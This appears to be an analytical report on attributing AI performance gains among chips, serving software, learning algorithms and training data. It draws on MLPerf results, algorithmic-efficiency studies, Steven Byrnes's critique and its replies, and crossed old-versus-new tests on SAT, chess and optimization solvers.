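MLCommons published v6.1 on September 16, 2026. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that NVIDIA's software delivered up to 1.6 times the performance of v6.0. If that factor applied to DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, the gain over the year would be about 4.4 times. But 1.6 is the best case, and the report does not name the test that produced it, so multiplying the two figures may combine different benchmarks.

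A rule change may also account for some of the v6.1 gains. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), MLCommons newly allowed speculative decoding, the guess-and-check approach behind multi-token prediction, in two interactive tests. Any chip using it for the first time would run those tests faster even if its kernels stayed the same.

The round also included Vera Rubin, which was 95% faster than GB300 with 72 chips. That gain is smaller than the one GB300 got from six months of software improvements on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, and not much larger than the 1.6-fold gain that followed. But Vera Rubin's software was still new, as it was in MLPerf Training.

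AMD had the highest total throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline and server scenarios, but it used 512 MI355X chips, while NVIDIA's largest GB300 and GB200 systems had 288. The ranking therefore reflects the number of chips as well as the speed of each. AMD had entered no DeepSeek-R1 results in v6.0, so its software had clearly improved a lot.

### Throughput against speed per user

Every serving system has a range of operating points, because larger batches produce more tokens in total but deliver them to each user more slowly. Patel and colleagues draw each system as a curve of throughput per chip against interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. The columns of the worked example above are two such curves, and each MLPerf scenario is a single point on a system's curve. The offline scenario has no minimum speed, while for DeepSeek-R1 the server scenario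 requires about 12 tokens per second and the interactive one about 67.

The performance ratio between two systems depends on the speed per user at which they are compared. Patel and colleagues compared GB200 racks with B200 servers, which hold eight chips each. The chips are nearly identical on paper. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) lists about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth for both, and 4-bit arithmetic speeds of 9 PFLOP/s for the B200 and 10 PFLOP/s for the GB200. But at 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 chip produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, the advantage almost disappeared and GB200 cost more per token.

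The rack's fast links explain the pattern. At 60 tokens per second, batches are large enough to benefit from spreading experts over many chips. At 130, batches are so small that the work fits within one eight-chip server, so the larger rack adds little.

Headline ratios often come from speeds near the limit of what the older system can offer. Patel and colleagues report that GB300 reached up to 65 times the H100's throughput per chip with both using 8-bit numbers, although GB300's 16-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. The explanation is probably the same as in the 24-token row of the worked example. As the older system approaches its highest speed, its throughput falls toward zero, so the ratio can grow without limit.

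The same effect probably inflates the 28-fold gain per chip between GB300 and Vera Rubin on Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints. According to the footnote to NVIDIA's comparison, each GB300 chip was serving one request at about 56 tokens per second, while each Rubin chip was serving 32 requests at about 50 tokens per second each. On GB300, 90% of users got the first token within 2.3 seconds, against 4.7 seconds on Rubin. A comparison at a lower speed per user, where GB300 could use larger batches, would probably give a smaller ratio.

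The speeds of commercial services give some idea of which part of the curve matters. According to Patel and colleagues, the typical provider offering DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit form in early 2026 delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user. That lies between the limits of MLPerf's server and interactive scenarios, so neither score measures performance at the speed most customers got.

The mix of requests also changes the curve. Older InferenceX tests sent single requests of fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici and colleagues argue that this misrepresents agents, whose requests have long histories and reuse most of their context. A system with excellent kernels but poor routing could do well on the fixed-length test and badly on agent traffic, where poor routing would make it process the same history again.

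## The view that algorithms contribute most

Better algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic in a job, which is W in the accounting identity, while faster kernels and better serving methods leave it almost unchanged. The case for putting algorithms first is based on how fast W seems to fall. By the best-known estimate, the FLOP needed to train a language model to a given quality halve about every eight months. The peak performance of the chips in leading training runs grows more slowly, by a factor of 1.41 a year, which means it doubles every two years.

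Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by counting FLOP instead of timing runs. They choose a test score, find the model from each year that reaches it with the fewest FLOP, and compare the counts. The count doesn't depend on chip speed or utilization, so N, P and u have no effect on the result.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image classifiers. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as the target. For most later networks, they trained public versions until each reached that accuracy, then calculated the training FLOP by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the data set and the number of passes over the data. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 1/44 of AlexNet's FLOP, because it took 1/22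 as many passes and half the FLOP in each. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the training data, but it was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4.

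They still consider 44 an underestimate, because developers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. The count also leaves out gains from smaller number formats, higher utilization and better kernels, which can be large. In DawnBench, a contest that recorded the cost of training a classifier to a fixed accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for that accuracy fell only about 10-fold over four years.

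### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to published results instead of retraining old models. They collected 231 language models with known scores on two standard sets of text and started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = A / Mᵃ + B / Dᵇ

M is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that algorithmic progress makes each parameter and token more effective at a steady rate each year, so a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and training tokens than it does. Training FLOP are proportional to M × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. In their preferred version, the FLOP needed to reach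 a given loss halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The paper's most quoted figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation. It uses a rate pooled from their ten best-fitting formulas, slightly faster than halving every 8.4 months. Small differences in the rate compound over nine years. Halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the confidence interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

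No pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 22,000-fold. The extrapolation also does not account for some innovations helping more at larger scale. The effects of date and computing are hard to separate because developers introduced new methods while building ever larger models. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimates, argued that dropping this assumption could make estimated progress up to nine times slower.

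Even at face value, the estimate puts algorithms ahead of chips but behind computing per training run, which grew about a million-fold over the same period, mostly because developers spent more. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute, of which algorithms account for about 42% on a logarithmic scale. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and attributed 5–40% of the improvement in the models' scores to algorithms.

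### The falling price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of inference in money instead of FLOP. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took the prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting all the tokens matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

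They kept only the models for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. They then regressed the logarithm of the price on the score and the date to measure how fast the price of a fixed score fell. This fall has at least three causes: cheaper hardware, better algorithms, and competition that reduces sellers' margins.

To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the regression for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Providers of these models compete directly, so their prices should stay close to computing costs. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware cost gives the share due to algorithms. Dividing the faster fall in closed-model prices by the fall in open-weight prices gives the effect of competition. The table shows these calculations for two tests, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics).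 It uses the rate for all models instead of a separate rate for closed models.

| Annual factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight fall ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.15 | 2.5 |

Algorithms are estimated to lower prices by a factor of about 3 a year on both tests. On a logarithmic scale, that is 70% of the price fall on GPQA-Diamond and 48% on AIME, so algorithms are the largest contributor on each. Changing the hardware estimate has little effect on this result. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The Epoch AI estimate they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, which would put the factor for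 algorithms at about 3.6. Epoch AI's later estimate of 49% annual growth would put it at 3.1.

The estimate depends much more on the choice of models. The 90% confidence intervals for algorithms run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, the factor for algorithms dropped to 1.9 on AIME. On GPQA-Diamond it dropped to 0.85, meaning a given score became slightly more expensive. They had too few open-weight results on a software engineering test to calculate a figure for algorithms.

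The price of a given GPQA-Diamond score also fell faster among better models, by 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold among the weakest. But the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, because leading models became larger and wrote longer answers. When the regression held cost constant, GPQA-Diamond scores improved only about half as fast, so part of the apparent progress came from using more computing on each question.

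### Saving time on professional tasks

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured progress by how much time AI models save people at work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each completed a task from their profession, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year later that a model was released.

To split this gain between compute and algorithms, Merali estimated how task time varies with the FLOP used in training. A tenfold increase was associated with a reduction of about 6%, and training compute in the sample grew about 6.1-fold a year. Growth in compute therefore accounts for 4.8 log points (roughly percent) of the total yearly reduction of 8.3, and Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 to algorithms. The paper's discussion gives this split as 58% and 42%, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%.

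Both splits are weak evidence. The p-value for the effect of computing is about 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the estimate. A 95% interval for computing's share would run from below zero to well over 100%. The subtraction may also understate the contribution of algorithms. Newer models tend to have used more computing, so a regression on computing alone attributes to computing some of the benefit of their better algorithms.

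### What the remainder contains

Merali compares the 44% to a Solow residual, the growth in output that growth in labor and capital does not explain. *The Price of Progress* calculates its share for algorithms the same way, by subtracting what it can measure and assigning the rest to algorithms. Such a remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers did not measure, such as better software and training data.

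In MLPerf's offline scenario, NVIDIA's serving software improved within about six months to produce 1.68 times as many tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 on the same chips. A provider with the same gain could cut its price by 40% without changing the model or the hardware. *The Price of Progress* would count the entire cut as algorithmic progress. The paper's definition of algorithms also includes better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

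Merali's remainder includes the software stack, but less directly. Faster software reduces the time a task takes by shortening the wait for an answer. Estimates of training FLOP often assume a utilization rate, so if better software raised the true rate, the additional FLOP would also appear as algorithmic progress. Merali says the remainder contains software optimization and users' growing skill, among other things.

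| Study | Quantity measured | Includes software stack? | Includes better data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | FLOP to a fixed accuracy | No | No, all models used the same images |
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP to a fixed loss | No | Yes |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed score | Yes | Yes |
| Merali | Time to finish a task | Partly | Yes |

Company statements can also mix the factors. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. He included gains from running a model more efficiently on the same hardware, which belong to the software stack.

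### Byrnes's objection and the nanochat example

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the annual factors of 3 or 4 greatly overstate improvements in learning algorithms, meaning changes to a model's design and the way it learns, apart from its data and the hardware it runs on. Byrnes agrees that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was a major advance. He allows perhaps another factor of 10 for everything since 2018, or about 30% a year.

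Byrnes multiplies three factors to get this figure. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute a factor of 2 or 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested five smaller changes, which together contribute a factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes includes another factor of 2 for methods that those experiments did not cover. The product is about 9.

Byrnes then checks his account against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. Byrnes divides this roughly 600-fold fall in cost into four factors.

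| Factor | Byrnes's guess | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software stack | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |
| Product | 600 | 100% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's figure of 30% annual growth in performance per dollar over seven years. Rental prices support this figure. A TPU v3 device delivered 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour, and an H100 delivers 989 TFLOP/s for about $3, or 6.3 times as much per dollar. Byrnes chose the other three factors to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, and says he did not check them in detail.

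### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes revised the post in response to replies from several readers. In his first version, he had estimated that learning algorithms contributed a gain of 3 to 5 times since the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data.

One reader listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the experiments behind Byrnes's estimate had not tested. The reader said that Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, provides about a factor of 2 by itself. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments, replied that they were meant to explain progress up to 2023 and deliberately left out later methods. Byrnes's factor of 10 is therefore least certain for the most recent years.

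The same reader doubted that the software stack had contributed much, since published utilization in large training runs stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025. Another reader pointed out that GPT-2 was trained on TPUs, which reach a higher share of their peak performance than GPUs do when multiplying matrices. That would make a stack factor of 2.5 unlikely unless OpenAI's original run was very inefficient.

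Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) compares the original GPT-2 with a 2024 replication by Karpathy that cost $672. Gundlach estimates that hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, fewer FLOP for about 3, and everything else for about 2.25, which is close to Byrnes's figure for the software stack. But the hardware estimate uses a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, twice its dense 16-bit peak. With the dense figure, the hardware factor falls to about 5.5 and the remainder rises to about 4.

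Counting FLOP directly gives a similar answer. If GPT-2's training processed 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy estimates, the accounting identity implies that OpenAI's utilization was around 11% of peak. Karpathy's replication, with 30 billion tokens, reached about 40%. The original run would have been inefficient enough to explain a stack factor of 2.5 or more. However, the token count could be wrong by a factor of three, which would make the utilization estimate wrong by the same factor.

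### Better data as a hidden factor

Byrnes identifies data as the largest factor. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat learned from educational text filtered from the web. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. As evidence, Millidge cites the revenue of the data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each and apparently came mostly from large AI laboratories.

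Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, has moved toward this position. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This figure includes post-training, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions or reason. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Ho thinks the two designs are too similar to explain a gain that large, and that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference.

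Distillation can make algorithmic gains look very large. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual FLOP count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. This may help explain why MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025 for matching an earlier model's performance.

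Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the 3-fold annual gain reported in *The Price of Progress*. A reader objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving, so a small model trained on the newest one can match a bigger model trained on its predecessor. The price of a given score then keeps falling even if the distillation method stays the same.

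Gundlach doubts that data contributes most. He estimates that entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun, which holds the data fixed, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Almost all of their reduction in training time came from using fewer FLOP. The software stack contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, though the starting program was already well optimized. These estimates are approximate because Gundlach had AI models work out the FLOP counts from the contest's records.

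Gundlach also separates the quality of a data set from the way developers use it. GPT-2 probably read the same text about ten times, whereas Karpathy's replications read a larger collection once. Gundlach estimates that better text alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, and he attributes the rest to choosing the right amount of data and not repeating it. His estimates come from a single test, HellaSwag, and the filtered text may suit that test unusually well.

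In March 2026, nanochat's developers switched to a different data set, which cut the time to match GPT-2 on the same eight chips from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of 1.37. That one change gave nearly as large a gain as Gundlach estimates for a year of algorithmic work on the speedrun.

The share of gains credited to algorithms also depends on whether data selection counts as algorithmic. Another of Byrnes's readers noted that software, not human editors, had filtered nanochat's educational text, and considered this an algorithmic improvement. Counting Byrnes's entire data factor as algorithmic would raise algorithms' share of the nanochat gain from 25% to 58%.

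## The view that the shares cannot be cleanly separated

Some researchers doubt that chips, software and algorithms each have a separate gain, as people who consider one of them the most important assume. A kernel may help more on a new chip than on an old one, and a model design may help more in a large training run than in a small one. The total speed-up can still be measured, but each factor's share then depends on choices that the measurement does not determine.

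The accounting identity doesn't remove the problem, because a change in utilization can come from the hardware, the software or both.

### The order of the changes

Suppose an old chip with old software generates 100 tokens per second. New software alone raises this to 150, the new chip alone raises it to 200, and both together raise it to 450.

| Tokens per second | Old software | New software |
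|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 | 150 |
| New chip | 200 | 450 |

An analyst who changes the chip first attributes a 2x gain to the chip and 2.25x to the software. An analyst who changes the software first attributes 1.5x to the software and 3x to the chip. The total gain is 4.5x in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, the chip's share is 46% in the first case and 73% in the second, so which factor appears to contribute more depends on the order of the changes, even though the four measurements are the same.

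If the two gains were independent, making both changes would give 300 tokens per second (100 × 2 × 1.5). The remaining factor of 1.5 appears only when the new chip runs the new software, for instance because the software uses circuits that the old chip lacks.

A common solution is to take the geometric mean over the possible orders. This gives 2.45 for the chip (the mean of 2 and 3) and 1.84 for the software (the mean of 1.5 and 2.25), which also multiply to 4.5. In logarithms, this average is the Shapley value, a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to divide the gains of image classifiers among computing, training images and algorithms, which have six possible orders.

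Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but with only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the still later BiT-L, so each share describes only one pair of models. Most of the accuracies behind the averages are also estimates, because nobody trained a 2012 design with a much later computing budget. Erdil and Besiroglu predicted these accuracies from a formula fitted to 124 models, and they warn that it may fail far from the data.

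Averaging also has problems even when all the measurements exist. In the example, it splits the extra 1.5 equally between hardware and software, which is only a convention. The result changes if the analyst counts the compiler and kernels as separate factors. If the extra 1.5 needs the new chip, compiler and kernels together, the average splits it three ways. The chip's credit then drops from 2.45 to 2.29 and the software's rises from 1.84 to 1.97, even though the machines are the same.

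The average gain of 1.84 also does not match what any customer gets. Someone who keeps the old chip gains a factor of 1.5 from the new software, and someone who already has the new chip gains a factor of 2.25.

### Scale and the point of comparison

The same difficulty arises between algorithms and computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tests whether the gains from separate innovations multiply, as most estimates assume. They ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring the FLOP needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

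The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the model rescales its intermediate numbers. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting parameters, gave a factor of 1.67 over an older rule, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. A different activation function, the curve each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

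If the gains multiplied, undoing four of these design changes at once should have raised the FLOP needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

They suggest explaining the gap with an analogy. A modern car with a Model T engine would probably be worse than the original Model T because the parts would not fit together, so testing each part this way exaggerates its contribution. Even the measured totals depend on the method. Reading them from single training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

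Gundlach and colleagues next trained both designs at a range of sizes. The gap between the loss and 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that text, shrank in proportion to FLOP^−0.093 for the Transformer and FLOP^−0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the LSTM's FLOP must therefore rise with the 1.39 power of the Transformer's (0.093 ÷ 0.067). Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's FLOP multiplies the ratio between the two by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's FLOP at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of about 4.4.

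They found a second change whose value grows with scale. Under an influential 2020 recommendation, a developer with ten times the FLOP would have made the model about 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as many training tokens. In 2022, researchers showed that model size and training tokens should grow by about the same factor. The mistake hardly mattered in small runs but wasted a lot of compute in large ones.

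Extending these trends to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the following reconstruction.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, which is a factor of about 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues.

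The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the scaling tests, whose Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. By the usual formula, the largest took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 budget is roughly 65,000 times as large. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at small scale. The gain from rebalancing is calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice.

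The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The finding that the Transformer's lead grows is much safer than any figure for 2023, because the lead grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Whether hardware or algorithms contribute more may depend on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer who trains with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may be worth a factor of 20, while ten years of Moore's law would give 32. For developers with the largest compute budgets, algorithms contribute far more than hardware. Part of the apparent gain from better algorithms is then the effect of larger budgets on an algorithm that already existed.

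The apparent rate of progress also depends on the reference model. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to Transformers without experts.

Choosing a different target score has a similar effect. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the FLOP needed to classify 60% of images correctly halve every 7.7 months, while the FLOP needed for 88% halve every three weeks. Early designs can barely reach the higher score with any amount of computing, so nearly all of the improvement at that level counts as algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown used a low target, AlexNet's accuracy, which may be one reason they found slower progress.

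A developer can still state a gain at a given budget over a given baseline, but a single annual rate, such as 3 times a year, is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the baseline.

### Joint design of chips, kernels and training recipes

Hardware, software and algorithm designers together produce the gains from training in fewer bits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so shorter numbers let a hardware designer fit more multipliers on the same chip.

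These circuits have no effect until someone writes kernels that use them. If a kernel takes too long to prepare the numbers, it cancels out the time saved by faster multiplication, which is how AMD's 4-bit training lost much of its benefit.

Fast kernels are still not enough, because rounding can stop a model from learning. Training adds up many small corrections to the parameters, and if rounding pushes them in the same direction at every step, the errors build up. The training recipe therefore has to avoid this consistent bias, which researchers call unbiased gradient estimation. *Quartet II* (2026) proposes a better way of doing this for NVIDIA's 4-bit format.

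Research on low-precision number formats sometimes came before the hardware that supports them. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* cites BinaryConnect, a 2015 method for training with single-bit parameters, which was published before NVIDIA's data-center chips had 16-bit hardware. For NVIDIA's later 4-bit training recipe, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists separate teams for number formats, software and infrastructure, but several researchers belong to two of them and one belongs to all three.

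The step from GB200 to GB300, which raised only the 4-bit peak, shows how hard it is to assign the gain.

| Peak per chip | 8-bit recipe | 4-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 5 PFLOP/s | 10 PFLOP/s |
| GB300 | 5 PFLOP/s | 15 PFLOP/s |

Replacing both the old chip and the old recipe with the new ones triples the peak. If the chip changes first, the peak stays the same until the new recipe triples it. If the recipe changes first, it doubles the peak, and the new chip then raises it by a factor of 1.5. The geometric mean over both orders gives the chip a factor of 1.22 and the recipe a factor of 2.45.

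Other accounting methods give different answers. The accounting identity puts the whole factor of 3 into P, the chip's peak in the format used. In a comparison of two MLPerf rounds on GB200, the move to 4 bits would count as a software gain, just as NVIDIA counts 8-bit attention among its software improvements. The people who developed the rounding methods could reasonably call it an algorithmic gain. All three descriptions are defensible, but combining them would count the same gain three times.

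Hardware also affects algorithms in a way that such tables don't show. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes that faster chips let researchers run more experiments in the same time, so they find better algorithms sooner. The resulting fall in W looks purely algorithmic, although some of it would have come later if chips had been slower.

### Counting one gain twice

Steven Byrnes gives two examples in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* of how joint gains lead to double counting. In one, a company buys more chips and then has to restore its utilization. Multiplying the increase in chips by the gain from restoring utilization counts that gain twice.

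In the other example, a company buys a chip that supports a shorter number format. Its staff adapt the training method and the kernels until the format works with little loss of quality, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The company may call this algorithmic progress, while an outside analyst sees a chip with more peak FLOP/s per dollar and records the same 1.3 as hardware. Counting both gives an apparent gain of 1.69. After five such upgrades, the true gain would be 3.7 and the apparent gain nearly 14.

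Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates Dario Amodei's guess of a roughly fourfold gain per year. He reads the guess as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, far more than he can find in better learning algorithms. He is inferring how Anthropic counts these gains without having seen its method, and he admits that he is still confused about the claim. Amodei may also be including better data, or methods that let models handle longer texts.

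### Crossed tests

Those who think the shares can be separated reply that one can run the old software on the new hardware and the new software on the old hardware. This crossed test measures all four combinations instead of assuming the results for some of them.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new programs for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

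| Average number of problems solved | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 53 | 94 |
| 2019 computer | 80 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer beat the old solvers on the new one by 94 solved problems to 80. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group solved, the two groups tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

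About half of the 138 additional problems in the table are a joint gain that needs both the new computer and the new solvers. The new computer adds 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones, so its share of the total improvement is 20% if the computer is upgraded first and 70% if the solvers are. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 45% and software 55%. The true joint gain may be larger, since the best combination solved nearly every problem and had little room to improve.

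Some of this comes from solvers adapted to newer machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, while a solver from 2016 solved 106 there. Fichte and colleagues suspect the cause is MapleSat19's advanced data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano divides progress into better software, bigger computers and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposes two matches to tell them apart. The first measures how little computing a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on the old machine, which gives the improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The second measures how much computing the old engine needs to catch up with the new engine running on the new machine,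 which also includes the effect of adaptation.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the 2013 version of the chess program Stockfish needed 32 times the computing to match a version from about 2021. Computers of similar cost had become only 8 times as fast. Giving the old version 8 times the computing closed 189 points of the gap in Elo, the standard chess rating. That is half of the gap on one rating list, which compares many engines, and 30% on another, which pits Stockfish versions against each other. Hardware's share of the gain therefore depends on the rating list, even when it is measured by playing games.

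Linear-program solvers find the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that an old solver ran about 20 times as fast on a modern processor as on an 870 MHz Pentium III. On the modern machine, the best new solvers were about 9 times as fast as the best old ones on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Multiplying the hardware and solver gains gives totals of about 180 and 1,000, but these measurements don't include the new solvers on the old machine.

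Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a test in both directions, but Koch and colleagues could not run the new solvers on the old machine, because none supports 32-bit computers. The totals are valid for hardware first and software second, but the reverse order might give different shares. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones used only one, so the factors of 9 and 50 include some benefit from cores that a 2001 desktop computer didn't have.

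*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a 780,000-fold software gain by a separate estimate of a 570,000-fold hardware gain to get a combined gain of 450 billion-fold. That figure is correct only if the 1991 solver would have run 570,000 times as fast on the newer machines.

The scoring of unsolved problems can matter more than either factor. One standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems includes 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern computer. On that collection, Koch and colleagues measured an overall software speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. The speed-up rose to 8,125 when they counted each unsolved problem as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit. They recommend reporting the speed-up on problems that both generations can solve, and separately the number of problems that only the new generation can solve.

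### Why AI researchers rarely run them

Old AI chips often can't run new models. A V100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2017, has at most 32 GB of memory and no 8-bit floating-point hardware. Storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters in 16 bits each would take at least 42 V100s, not counting memory for training data. Old kernels also can't use number formats that didn't exist when engineers wrote them.

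The comparison also takes much more compute than it does for solvers. Two factors need four runs and three need eight, and each combination needs its own tuning for a fair test. Gundlach and colleagues completed their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, but only by using tiny models. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, small experiments don't give the shares for large runs, and large runs take too much compute to repeat just for a comparison.

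For some combinations of hardware, software and algorithms, the gain has no finite value. A 1990s chess engine lost all 1,000 games in a test against modern Stockfish, which shows that it is weaker but not by how much. Likewise, an old model design may never reach a modern score on any budget.

It is also hard to get old systems tuned well. AI companies gain little from improving software for chips they no longer sell or rent. Fichte and colleagues chose not to invite others to repeat their contest because today's developers would optimize their own solvers for the old computer, putting the old solvers at a disadvantage.

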